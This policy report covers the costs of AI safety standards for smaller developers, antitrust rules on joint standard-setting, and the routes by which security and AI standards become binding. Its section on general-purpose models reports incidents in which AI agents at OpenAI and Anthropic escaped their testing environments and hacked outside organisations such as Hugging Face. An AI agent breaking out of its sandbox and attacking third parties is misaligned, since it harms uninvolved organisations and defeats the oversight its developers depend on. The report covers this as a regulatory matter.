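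Within this group, a company that trains very large models should still pay proportionately less than one that trains smaller ones, because much of the compliance work is similar for both. Companies in several markets may also need more than one certificate. CEPA expects many to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the overlapping European standard. It thinks large firms can absorb the cost of duplication, while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

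The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the Commission's 2021 study for giving only a total cost for the whole industry, because a total can't show whether small firms carry a disproportionate share or whether companies pass the cost on to consumers.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers some evidence of how a costly rule affects small firms. The European Commission's forecasts are of little use here because, according to Voss, its assessment of the GDPR counted what companies would save by following one European law instead of many national ones, but not what they would spend on compliance.

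*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

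*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and that the number of new ones fell by half.

The study of suppliers is the more useful comparison. A website owner that shared legal responsibility for its suppliers had a reason to stay with suppliers it knew. Under a new safety law, a bank that buys AI might likewise stay with developers it knows. A certificate could help small developers that can afford one, because it gives the bank a reason to trust a company it has never heard of.

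The comparison with the GDPR fails in other ways. The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which many apps and advertising companies relied on for income, while most safety standards don't take away anything a developer sells. The law also reached almost every organisation that handled Europeans' data, whereas the heaviest AI duties apply to fewer firms. Frontier AI was already concentrated because training is so expensive. A standard that costs $2 million a year will hardly affect who can enter a market where one training run costs far more, but it could easily stop a ten-person company from selling a medical chatbot.

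### How the cost moves down the supply chain

A ten-person company that offers a chatbot probably builds it on another company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) explains why the model's provider may do too little safety work, even though it could do that work once for all its customers.

Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies that use the same language model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider's does not. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because the agencies will pay more for a safer model. Events in Tsoy's model happen in this order:

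1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, *n*.
2. It bargains with each customer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each customer decides how much extra safety work to do for itself, *k*.
4. The customers compete for buyers.

The safety of a customer's product depends on *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is the customer's own safety work and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general safety training fits the needs of a, say, travel agency less well than the agency's own data does. Each customer aims for the level of safety at which further work would cost more than the accidents it prevents. As the provider does more safety work, the customer needs to do less to reach that level, and eventually does none.

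Suppose 20 customers each want a safety level of 12. A unit of safety work costs the same for everyone, ρ is ½, and the provider has enough bargaining power to keep half of its customers' gains. With flat subscription fees, the provider invests (20 × ½ × ½)² = 25 under Tsoy's formulas. The best investment for the provider and its customers together would be (20 × ½)² = 100.

The provider stops at 25 because its fees recover only half of what customers save. Going from 25 to 100 would cost the provider 75 and save each customer 5 units of its own work, because √100 − √25 = 5. The customers would save 100 in total, but the provider would earn only 50. The customers would be willing to pay for the extra work if they could agree to do it as a group, but each bargains alone.

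A standard could close this gap by setting either a minimum investment for the provider or a minimum safety level for the finished product, with quite different results. In the model, the first unit of the provider's work is free, so an investment of 25 costs 24.

| Rule | Provider's work | Each customer's work | Safety level | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 7 | 12 | 164 |
| Provider must reach 100 | 100 | 2 | 12 | 139 |
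| Product must reach 15 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 224 |

The rule for the provider lowers the total cost by 25, leaving the provider 25 worse off and the customers 50 better off. The product is no safer than before, because the customers cut back on their own work. The provider's investment would have to exceed 144 to raise the safety level above 12.

The rule for the product makes it safer, but customers pay for most of the work. They value the extra safety at less than it costs them, so the model becomes less attractive and the provider can't charge as much. Tsoy finds that neither kind of minimum reduces investment in safety as long as everyone stays in the market. If the minimum is too strict, though, customers may stop using the model or the provider may leave.

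A provider with few customers would probably leave first. In a market of five customers, a minimum of 100 would cost the provider about 77 after fees, compared with 25 in the market of 20. The safety work costs the same, but fewer customers benefit from it and help fund it through their fees. Tsoy suggests subsidising the provider's safety work and recovering some of the money by taxing the firms involved. In the market of 20, each customer could pay 1.5 towards the provider's extra work, and everyone would be better off.

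The model leaves out catastrophic risks, so it applies better to a chatbot's bad advice than to its help with biological weapons. It assumes perfect enforcement, identical customers and a single provider. Rival providers might invest more to attract customers, but they might also have less profit to spend on safety, as customers in Tsoy's model do when competition among them increases.

### Developers that publish their weights

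Developers that give their weights away may find it hardest to recover the cost of an audit. Some have other income. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models but also charges companies to run those models in its cloud. A university group or a small non-profit may have nothing similar to sell.

Even a company that earns money from hosting its model has trouble recovering the cost of a $2 million audit, because competitors can host the same model without paying for the audit and undercut any price that includes it. If the company hosts only a tenth of the model's total use, it has to recover the whole cost from that tenth.

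It is also unclear what the audit would cover. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen alone. Even at $1,000 each, checking them would cost over $150 million, and most of their makers would surely withdraw them instead. A standard could require an audit of only the original model, but anyone with the weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse dangerous requests, so the findings may not hold for the versions people use. An audit of what the model could do with its safeguards removed would stay valid for longer, and the developer would need only one for each model it released.

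Standards that require a developer to publish more can lead it to charge customers more. In an economic model by Xu and colleagues, a developer may charge business customers a low fee at first so that they gain experience with its AI model and stay. If a rule forces the developer to publish everything that helps customers adapt the AI model, some of that information also makes it easier for them to switch to a competitor. The developer may then stop trying to keep its customers and charge a high fee while it still has them. This can leave customers worse off, although the problem may disappear when they can transfer their experience to another AI model.

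### When a standard shuts out a competitor

A standard can exclude a firm through its rules as well as its cost. American antitrust law is relevant because competitors that write a standard together are making an agreement. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by examining how they affect competition.

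The Supreme Court first approved standard-setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring. According to Hovenkamp's *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), the Court became extremely suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s, but judges now apply the rule of reason to genuine ones. A challenger has to show that the group has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. A standards body that covers a whole industry usually has market power, so most cases depend on how it behaved.

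*Eliason* shows how hard it is to win such a case. A maker of commercial refrigerators sued the National Sanitation Foundation after the foundation refused to approve its design. The court sided with the foundation and said that a challenger must prove either that the standards body discriminated against it relative to competitors, or that the body's conduct as a whole was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable. The foundation's requirements were objectively reasonable, and manufacturers could consult them before building anything.

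The plaintiff in *Allied Tube* had a better case. It made plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings, and wanted the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code to allow plastic conduit. Makers of steel conduit organised to vote the proposal down regardless of its merits. According to the Supreme Court's 1988 opinion, they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote, and the proposal lost by four votes. The association later changed its position, and builders now use plastic conduit widely.

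In *Hydrolevel*, people working for one company used their positions at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to make a competitor's boiler safety device look unsafe. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that the society could be liable for what its volunteers did in its name. An AI standards body staffed by engineers on loan from a few developers would have good reason to check who answers questions about a competitor's model.

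These cases protect a small developer against rigged votes and unequal treatment, but probably not against high costs. If the Standards Authority for Frontier AI charged every developer $2 million for the same test, a firm with $10 million in revenue would have trouble proving discrimination. The firm would have a stronger argument if the Authority refused to test non-members' models or, without a good safety reason, wrote a requirement that only closed models could meet.

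### Hovenkamp's case for a standards body

Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, thinks that a properly run standards body is a better answer to AI's dangers than a simple agreement between companies to slow down. He argues that companies that agree on how fast to innovate will choose the most profitable pace, which is almost certainly much slower than the best pace for society. He also doubts that Congress can write good technical rules, because too many interest groups take part and legislation can't keep up with the technology.

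A standards body can still have real influence over its members, who can agree not to release or use a product it has identified as unsafe. Insurers may also refuse to cover products that don't meet the standard. Courts generally defer to the experts who write standards as long as the process is reasonable. About 600 private standards organisations operate in the United States.

Hovenkamp's argument applies best to products that engineers already know how to test. A refrigerator maker, for example, can build to a list of requirements. For some dangerous AI capabilities, no agreed test exists, so a standards body would rely more on the judgement of its members, who compete with the firm they are judging.

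### The proposed exemption

Some AI companies and senators think that existing law still makes cooperation too risky. On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Banks's office presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), but the bill's text goes further.

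The bill lists six kinds of risk. Four are theft or hostile use of AI by China and certain other countries, help with biological or other weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over an AI system. The other two are AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of those dangers, and weak protection against unauthorised access.

For these risks, the bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information and assistance, including software, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk concerned them and what they planned to restrict. An earlier House version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, mentioned exchanging information to coordinate such strategies, while the July bill expressly covers the agreements.

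To rely on the exemption in court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. Only an insubstantial part of the action could serve another purpose. Five developers that share the cost of a test for biological risks are clearly working on a listed risk, but they might lose the exemption if their emails show that they mostly wanted to save money. Work on less dramatic problems, such as a chatbot's false statements, would usually fall outside the bill.

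The bill says its protection for exchanging information doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it doesn't repeat these exclusions for agreements to delay or limit AI. Those agreements would still have to meet the exclusive-purpose test, and the government could ask a court to stop one that was likely to increase the listed risks overall. But the Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices from the public, so a small competitor might not learn about an agreement that affected it.

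Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* supports the bill, arguing that company lawyers stop engineers from contacting their counterparts at other firms because it is unclear what the law allows. The Law Reform Institute, its authors' organisation, advised the bill's sponsors. The main evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. He said that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

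The law became less clear in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still working on new ones. A company can ask the agencies about a specific plan, but an answer often takes months, and even a favourable one wouldn't stop a private lawsuit or a claim under state law. The Law Reform Institute's paper cites the example of cybersecurity, where the agencies issued reassuring guidance in 2014 and Congress still passed an exemption for information-sharing the next year.

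Small developers might benefit from a clear exemption, since they have fewer lawyers to study each proposal. They also currently have fewer chances to cooperate, because the Forum has no start-up members.

Opponents worry most about agreements to slow down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether such agreements needed special protection, and most opposed a formal exemption. Several preferred guidance from the agencies or quick answers about specific plans. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that a Supreme Court decision about engineers may prevent courts from accepting a safety benefit as an excuse for less competition. That objection also supports a point made by the bill's defenders, because it means a safety motive may not protect companies under existing law.

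The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't say how many experts replied. It also asked about slowing or coordinating new capabilities, so the answers are weaker evidence of whether companies need protection to share a test or a list of attackers.

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Officials have doubted the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, questioned their sincerity in asking for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller said that companies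 already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The bill would be easier to defend if it covered only information and assistance. A shared test helps other developers if its owners publish it, but an agreed delay can protect whichever developer is ahead. The bill's supporters can reply that when several companies have similar models, one company achieves little by holding its model back to prevent distillation, because a foreign developer can copy another company's model. Congress could reduce the danger of abuse by setting an end date for agreements to delay and publishing a summary of each notice. Senators also sought to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

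### What could help smaller developers

Lighter duties for small firms are the most direct remedy, but a team of 15 people that publishes a model able to help with biological weapons creates the same risk as a large company that does so. It makes more sense to base safety tests on what the model can do, and fees and paperwork on the size of the firm. A levy scaled to revenue would do this for fees.

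Any threshold also creates a jump in costs. If a requirement that costs $2 million to meet begins at $100 million in revenue, a firm that grows from $99 million to $101 million gains $2 million in sales and spends all of it on compliance. Phasing the requirement in over a range of revenues would avoid this, but would make the rules more complicated.

Free access to standards costs little to provide but doesn't save firms much. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) lists the price of standards and a case brought by the campaigner Carl Malamud's organisation among the problems with standardisation under the AI Act. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the organisation's favour that the public must have access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. If a small firm needed ten standards at €200 each, free copies would save it €2,000, less than 1% of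 Intellera's €301,200 estimate. Free access matters more to students, journalists and volunteers, who might find mistakes in a standard but have no budget to buy it.

Subsidised testing could save firms more. Intellera calculated that European innovation hubs and shared test facilities would cut its small firm's cost by 24%, from €301,200 to €229,444. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, recommends involving these hubs and facilities early to develop common technical, legal and management services. Some of the saving comes from many firms sharing a facility, and some comes from moving the cost to taxpayers. The Commission's simplification proposal includes an EU-wide regulatory sandbox, where firms can try out AI systems under supervision, but it would not start until 2028, according to a Council of the EU document.

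Governments have to be careful about what they subsidise. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a subsidy for each use of an AI model can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy, so its customers pay more than before. A grant for testing doesn't grow with use, so it should be less likely to have this effect. It would also reach open-weight developers that sell nothing.

Open membership would let small developers object to a requirement before it becomes expensive for them, but they would still need time to attend. At the rate used earlier, an expert who gives a tenth of the year costs an employer $30,000, and a start-up may have nobody to send even if the standards body covers that cost. Small firms could share a representative, as trade associations often do. Open membership also wouldn't have protected the plastic conduit in *Allied Tube*, because the steel makers won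 by signing up new members. A standards body can guard against this by limiting how many votes any one group of companies controls, requiring written reasons for a rejection, and letting the losing firm appeal to people who don't compete with it.

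## What makes a standard binding in software security and in AI safety

The steel companies in *Allied Tube* fought over the electrical code because many American states and cities had written it into law, which made a material left out of the code hard to sell. Most standards begin as voluntary, and firms can ignore them until someone outside the standards body makes them binding.

A standard's enforceability depends on who can demand that a firm comply, who can check whether it does, and what happens if it doesn't. A standard can be strong on one of these and weak on another. For example, a bank can write a safety standard into its contract with an AI developer but have no way to inspect the developer's systems. Enforceability also matters for costs, because in the earlier game between two firms, an optional standard didn't stop the careless firm from undercutting the careful one.

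### Five routes to binding force

The simplest way to make a standard binding is a private contract, in which a customer, bank or insurer makes compliance a condition of doing business. A government can set the same condition when it buys something, which binds every firm that wants public money without a law that covers everyone else. Lawmakers can also make a standard compulsory by referring to it in a statute, as they did with the electrical code.

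The EU usually leaves firms more choice. A law sets general requirements, and the European Commission asks the standards bodies to turn them into technical detail. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a set of answers about AI standards, explains that public authorities then bear the burden of proving that the firm does not comply. A firm may use another method, but it has to show that the method meets the requirements. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant", which slightly overstates the effect, since an authority can still prove otherwise.

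Courts and consumer-protection agencies can also make a standard binding. A firm that claims to meet a standard and doesn't may be liable for deception. In a negligence case, a judge or jury may use a standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. Following common practice isn't always enough to avoid liability. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for storm losses because their boats lacked working radios that would have received weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

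### Payment cards

Any shop that accepts the main payment cards has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Visa, Mastercard and other card networks set up a council to maintain the standard, but the council doesn't punish anyone for breaking it. The networks' contracts bind the banks that process card payments, and those banks' contracts bind the shops.

The checks depend on a merchant's size. A merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year generally needs a yearly on-site assessment, while a small one usually fills in a self-assessment questionnaire. After a breach, the card network charges the merchant's bank, which recovers the money from the merchant. The bank can also stop processing the merchant's card payments, which would put many merchants out of business.

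In 2014, for example, hackers stole about 60,000 card numbers from the restaurant chain P.F. Chang's. Mastercard charged the chain's payment processor about $1.93 million, and the processor passed the bill on to Chang's. Chang's asked its cyber insurer to pay, but a federal court in Arizona ruled in 2016 that the policy didn't cover liability the chain had accepted by contract.

Only $50,000 of that bill was a flat fee connected with PCI DSS compliance. About $1.72 million, or 89%, was for fraudulent charges, and the rest was for notifying cardholders and replacing their cards. The network charged mostly for the harm, which gives a merchant some reason to care about more than passing its assessment. Burnat and Davidson recommended liability of this kind for AI developers.

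Few private bodies have as much power as the card networks, because a shop that dislikes PCI DSS can't find a more lenient network that its customers also use. Since 2010, Nevada law has also required businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of the standard. The council can therefore change what Nevada law requires by updating the standard. This keeps the law up to date, but it gives a private body some of the legislature's power.

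### Selling to the US government

A company that wants to host federal data in its cloud normally needs an authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). An independent assessor usually tests the service against controls from NIST SP 800-53, the control catalogue that the SL5 draft also builds on. A federal official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other agencies can reuse the assessment, so here too one audit serves many customers. A provider that fails to maintain its security can lose its authorisation and the federal business that depends on it.

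Defence contractors are subject to a scheme called Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The Pentagon had for years required contractors that handle sensitive information to meet 110 requirements in another NIST document, SP 800-171, but largely let them score themselves. In January 2021 a contractor called MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company its real score was −142, on a scale that goes down to −203. MORSECORP corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company.

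In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The company had also used an outside email host without making sure the host's security was equivalent to FedRAMP's "moderate" level. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that makes false claims for payment. A whistleblower who starts such a case gets a share of the money recovered, which was $851,000 in this case. Any employee who knows the company's real score therefore has a financial reason to report a false one.

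CMMC adds outside assessors. The Pentagon began putting it into contracts in November 2025 and planned to require independent certification of many contractors from November 2026. A contractor without the required status can't win the contract. The first version of CMMC appeared in January 2020, so it took almost six years to reach contracts, even though the requirements behind it already existed.

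### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network and are sold in the EU, whoever buys them. Manufacturers have to design these products securely and fix their vulnerabilities. National authorities can order a product off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, so authorities have not yet enforced them. But since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

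The presumption of conformity is especially valuable under this law. The maker of a browser, password manager or operating system may assess its own product if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, it generally has to pay an outside assessor. If that assessment cost €50,000 (an invented figure), 1,000 manufacturers could save a total of €50 million by following the standards. This isn't cost pooling in the usual sense, because most of the saving would come from dropping an outside check, and buyers would have to rely more on the manufacturer's word.

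The standards bodies published the first of these standards on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The first sets general principles for managing security over a product's life, and later ones will give detailed requirements for particular types of product. A published standard doesn't create the presumption until the Commission also cites it in the Official Journal.

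### Security standards in court

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems three times and obtained data on more than 619,000 payment cards. The FTC accused Wyndham of unfair practices and of misleading customers about its security. Wyndham settled in 2015 without paying a fine. Under the resulting court order, it agreed to a security programme and yearly audits for up to 20 years against PCI DSS, a standard that had already bound it by contract.

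Following a standard can also give a firm legal protection. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include PCI DSS, FedRAMP and several NIST documents. A company can gain this protection without waiting for a regulator to ask it to follow one.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

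The AI Act relies on the same EU method as the Cyber Resilience Act. In May 2023, the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, credit and medical devices. It asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

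The first standard, EN 18286, finally appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for a quality management system at organisations that provide AI systems. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is a management-system standard.

EN 18286 now has legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates that effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard can claim a presumption of conformity with the quality-management requirements it covers. That presumption doesn't extend to the provider's training data or cybersecurity, because the standards for those areas are still in development.

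The presumption has little value yet because the duties it relates to don't apply until later. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards as one reason. With both standards and national authorities behind schedule, companies faced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Stand-alone systems in listed areas such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

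The regulation gives no figure for the extra burden, and its purpose was to justify the delay. Still, its reasoning fits the argument for cost pooling. If each firm has to work out what "accurate" or "robust" means in law, each pays its own lawyers and engineers to reach much the same answer. The delay also shows that when a law depends on standards, a slow committee can hold up the law.

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, examined an art installation whose software reads the emotions on viewers' faces and adapts a film to them. Using a private checklist from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, they improved the software until it met the criteria for reliability and fairness. They concluded that the checklist was useful preparation but couldn't replace harmonised standards. Under the AI Act, the provider of an emotion-recognition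 system may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or similar specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must hire an outside assessor, which could be expensive. Providers in most other areas the Act lists may assess themselves whether or not they have applied these standards or specifications.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't fill the gap either. The Commission asked for a separate quality-management standard because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those in the AI Act.

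National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The maximum is the lower of the two amounts for small firms and the higher for other firms. Nobody can say yet how strict the authorities will be.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Frontier developers fall under a different part of the AI Act, which already applies. It covers general-purpose models and puts extra duties on the most capable ones, including evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't asked anyone to write harmonised standards for these models. Developers instead have a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025.

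Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories get no presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can provide one, according to the European Parliament. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A developer that didn't sign must explain how else it meets the same legal duties.

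Parts of the Code leave a lot to interpretation. Commitment 8 requires a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is an entire report on what this commitment means and what to do first. It includes a detailed checklist, which could save developers some legal work if the Commission's enforcement staff read the commitment the same way. But the checklist can't create a presumption of conformity.

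*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million. The top rate is slightly higher than the 2.5% in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Commission can already impose it.

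The first test came quickly, in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's attacked three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The Office then formally asked both companies for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

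People quoted by Bloomberg said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission has not imposed a fine so far.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the law covered the incidents. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If it loses that argument, a developer could sign the Code, cause harm before release and escape the fine. The Code can't settle the question, because a voluntary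 document can't extend what the law behind it covers.

### State laws that enforce a developer's own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it uses national and international standards and industry best practices. It must follow that framework and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

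The law names no particular standard. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning is that AI changes so fast that an early rule might lock in the wrong practice, but waiting leaves the public exposed. California therefore trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies ways to verify developers' claims. The report adds that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and that early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, will shape the results for years.

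Only California's attorney general can sue for breaches of these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. The state learns about problems from incident reports, developers' summaries of their internal risk assessments, and employees, whom the law protects if they report a serious danger.

A fine this small may not change much by itself. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue saves $2 million a year by skipping a test it promised in its framework. A single $1 million fine would cost less than the test, even if the state were certain to find out. Under the AI Act's $300 million maximum, a 0.7% chance of the full fine would make skipping the test unprofitable. This comparison probably understates the effect of SB 53, because a prosecutor might count several violations and bad publicity could cost the developer more than the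 fine.

Enforcing whatever a company has promised can also discourage it from promising much. A developer that publishes an ambitious framework has more ways to break the law than one that publishes a vague one, so its lawyers may reasonably advise it to promise less. An independent standard with a minimum level would reduce this problem, because a developer couldn't lower its legal duty by rewriting its own framework.

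SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's law, the RAISE Act, applies from January 2027 and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. As long as the state laws stay similar, a developer can write one framework and adapt it for the other states, which saves most of the work of writing separate ones. If the states start to require different tests or incident forms, much of that saving will disappear.

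### Bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law that makes an AI safety standard binding on frontier developers. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate to require independent audits and to let the government, rather than AI companies, set mandatory standards. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. One of them would require outside audits of advanced AI developers.

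*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier AI that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | How it would bind developers |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
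| MONITOR Act | Approval required before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability when a model's unintended actions harm third parties |

The MONITOR Act would give a standard the most force before release, because a developer couldn't sell a model that failed the test. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would work more like Mastercard's bill to P.F. Chang's, since the developer would pay for harm whether or not it had passed a test. Most of that draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

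Without waiting for a law, the White House task force on advanced AI told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Developers may well comply, because the federal government is a large customer and can put pressure on them in other ways. But such a demand lasts only as long as the administration remains interested in it, and auditors still need a standard to audit against.

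### Contracts, public purchasing and lawsuits for AI

Private contracts already give some AI standards force. Customers ask for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and insurers ask for test results. A developer that loses its certificate may lose a contract or its insurance. But each customer decides separately, and a developer can sell to one that asks for less. No AI organisation controls access to customers as the card networks do. The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI might acquire some of this power if large cloud companies and buyers refused to deal with developers outside it, but they would then have to answer the antitrust concerns discussed in the last section.

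Government purchasing affects AI companies mostly through security rules. Like other cloud software, a cloud-based chatbot needs FedRAMP authorisation if a federal agency wants to use it with government data. The assessor checks whether the service protects that data, not whether the model would help someone make a weapon. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, building on schemes such as CMMC. These requirements could make part of the work on protecting model weights binding. The government could add safety evaluations to its contracts in the same way, without a new regulator, but it would need to agree on a test first.

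Existing deception law covers AI claims. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it right just 53% of the time on general text. The resulting order requires evidence for such claims. A standard makes these cases easier to bring, because a claim to have reached a defined score is, if false, much easier to disprove than a statement that a company "takes safety seriously."

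Negligence law is less certain for AI developers. A court can judge a cloud company's care against decades of published security practice, but for a frontier model it would find company frameworks that differ from each other, a Code of Practice that is itself open to interpretation, and very few settled tests. It might still hold a developer liable for omitting an obvious precaution, as in the tugboat case. Texas has taken a step towards Ohio's approach. Its AI law gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar one.

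### Are AI standards less enforceable?

People often assume that AI standards have less force than security standards. The table compares the two fields as of December 2026.

| Route | Software security | AI safety | Weaker for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private contract | Card networks can charge a merchant's bank or cut the merchant off | Individual customers and insurers set their own conditions | Yes |
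| Public purchasing | No FedRAMP authorisation or CMMC status, no contract | Security schemes cover AI products; no equivalent for model safety | Yes |
| Reference in law | Nevada requires PCI DSS by name | SB 53 enforces each developer's own framework | Yes |
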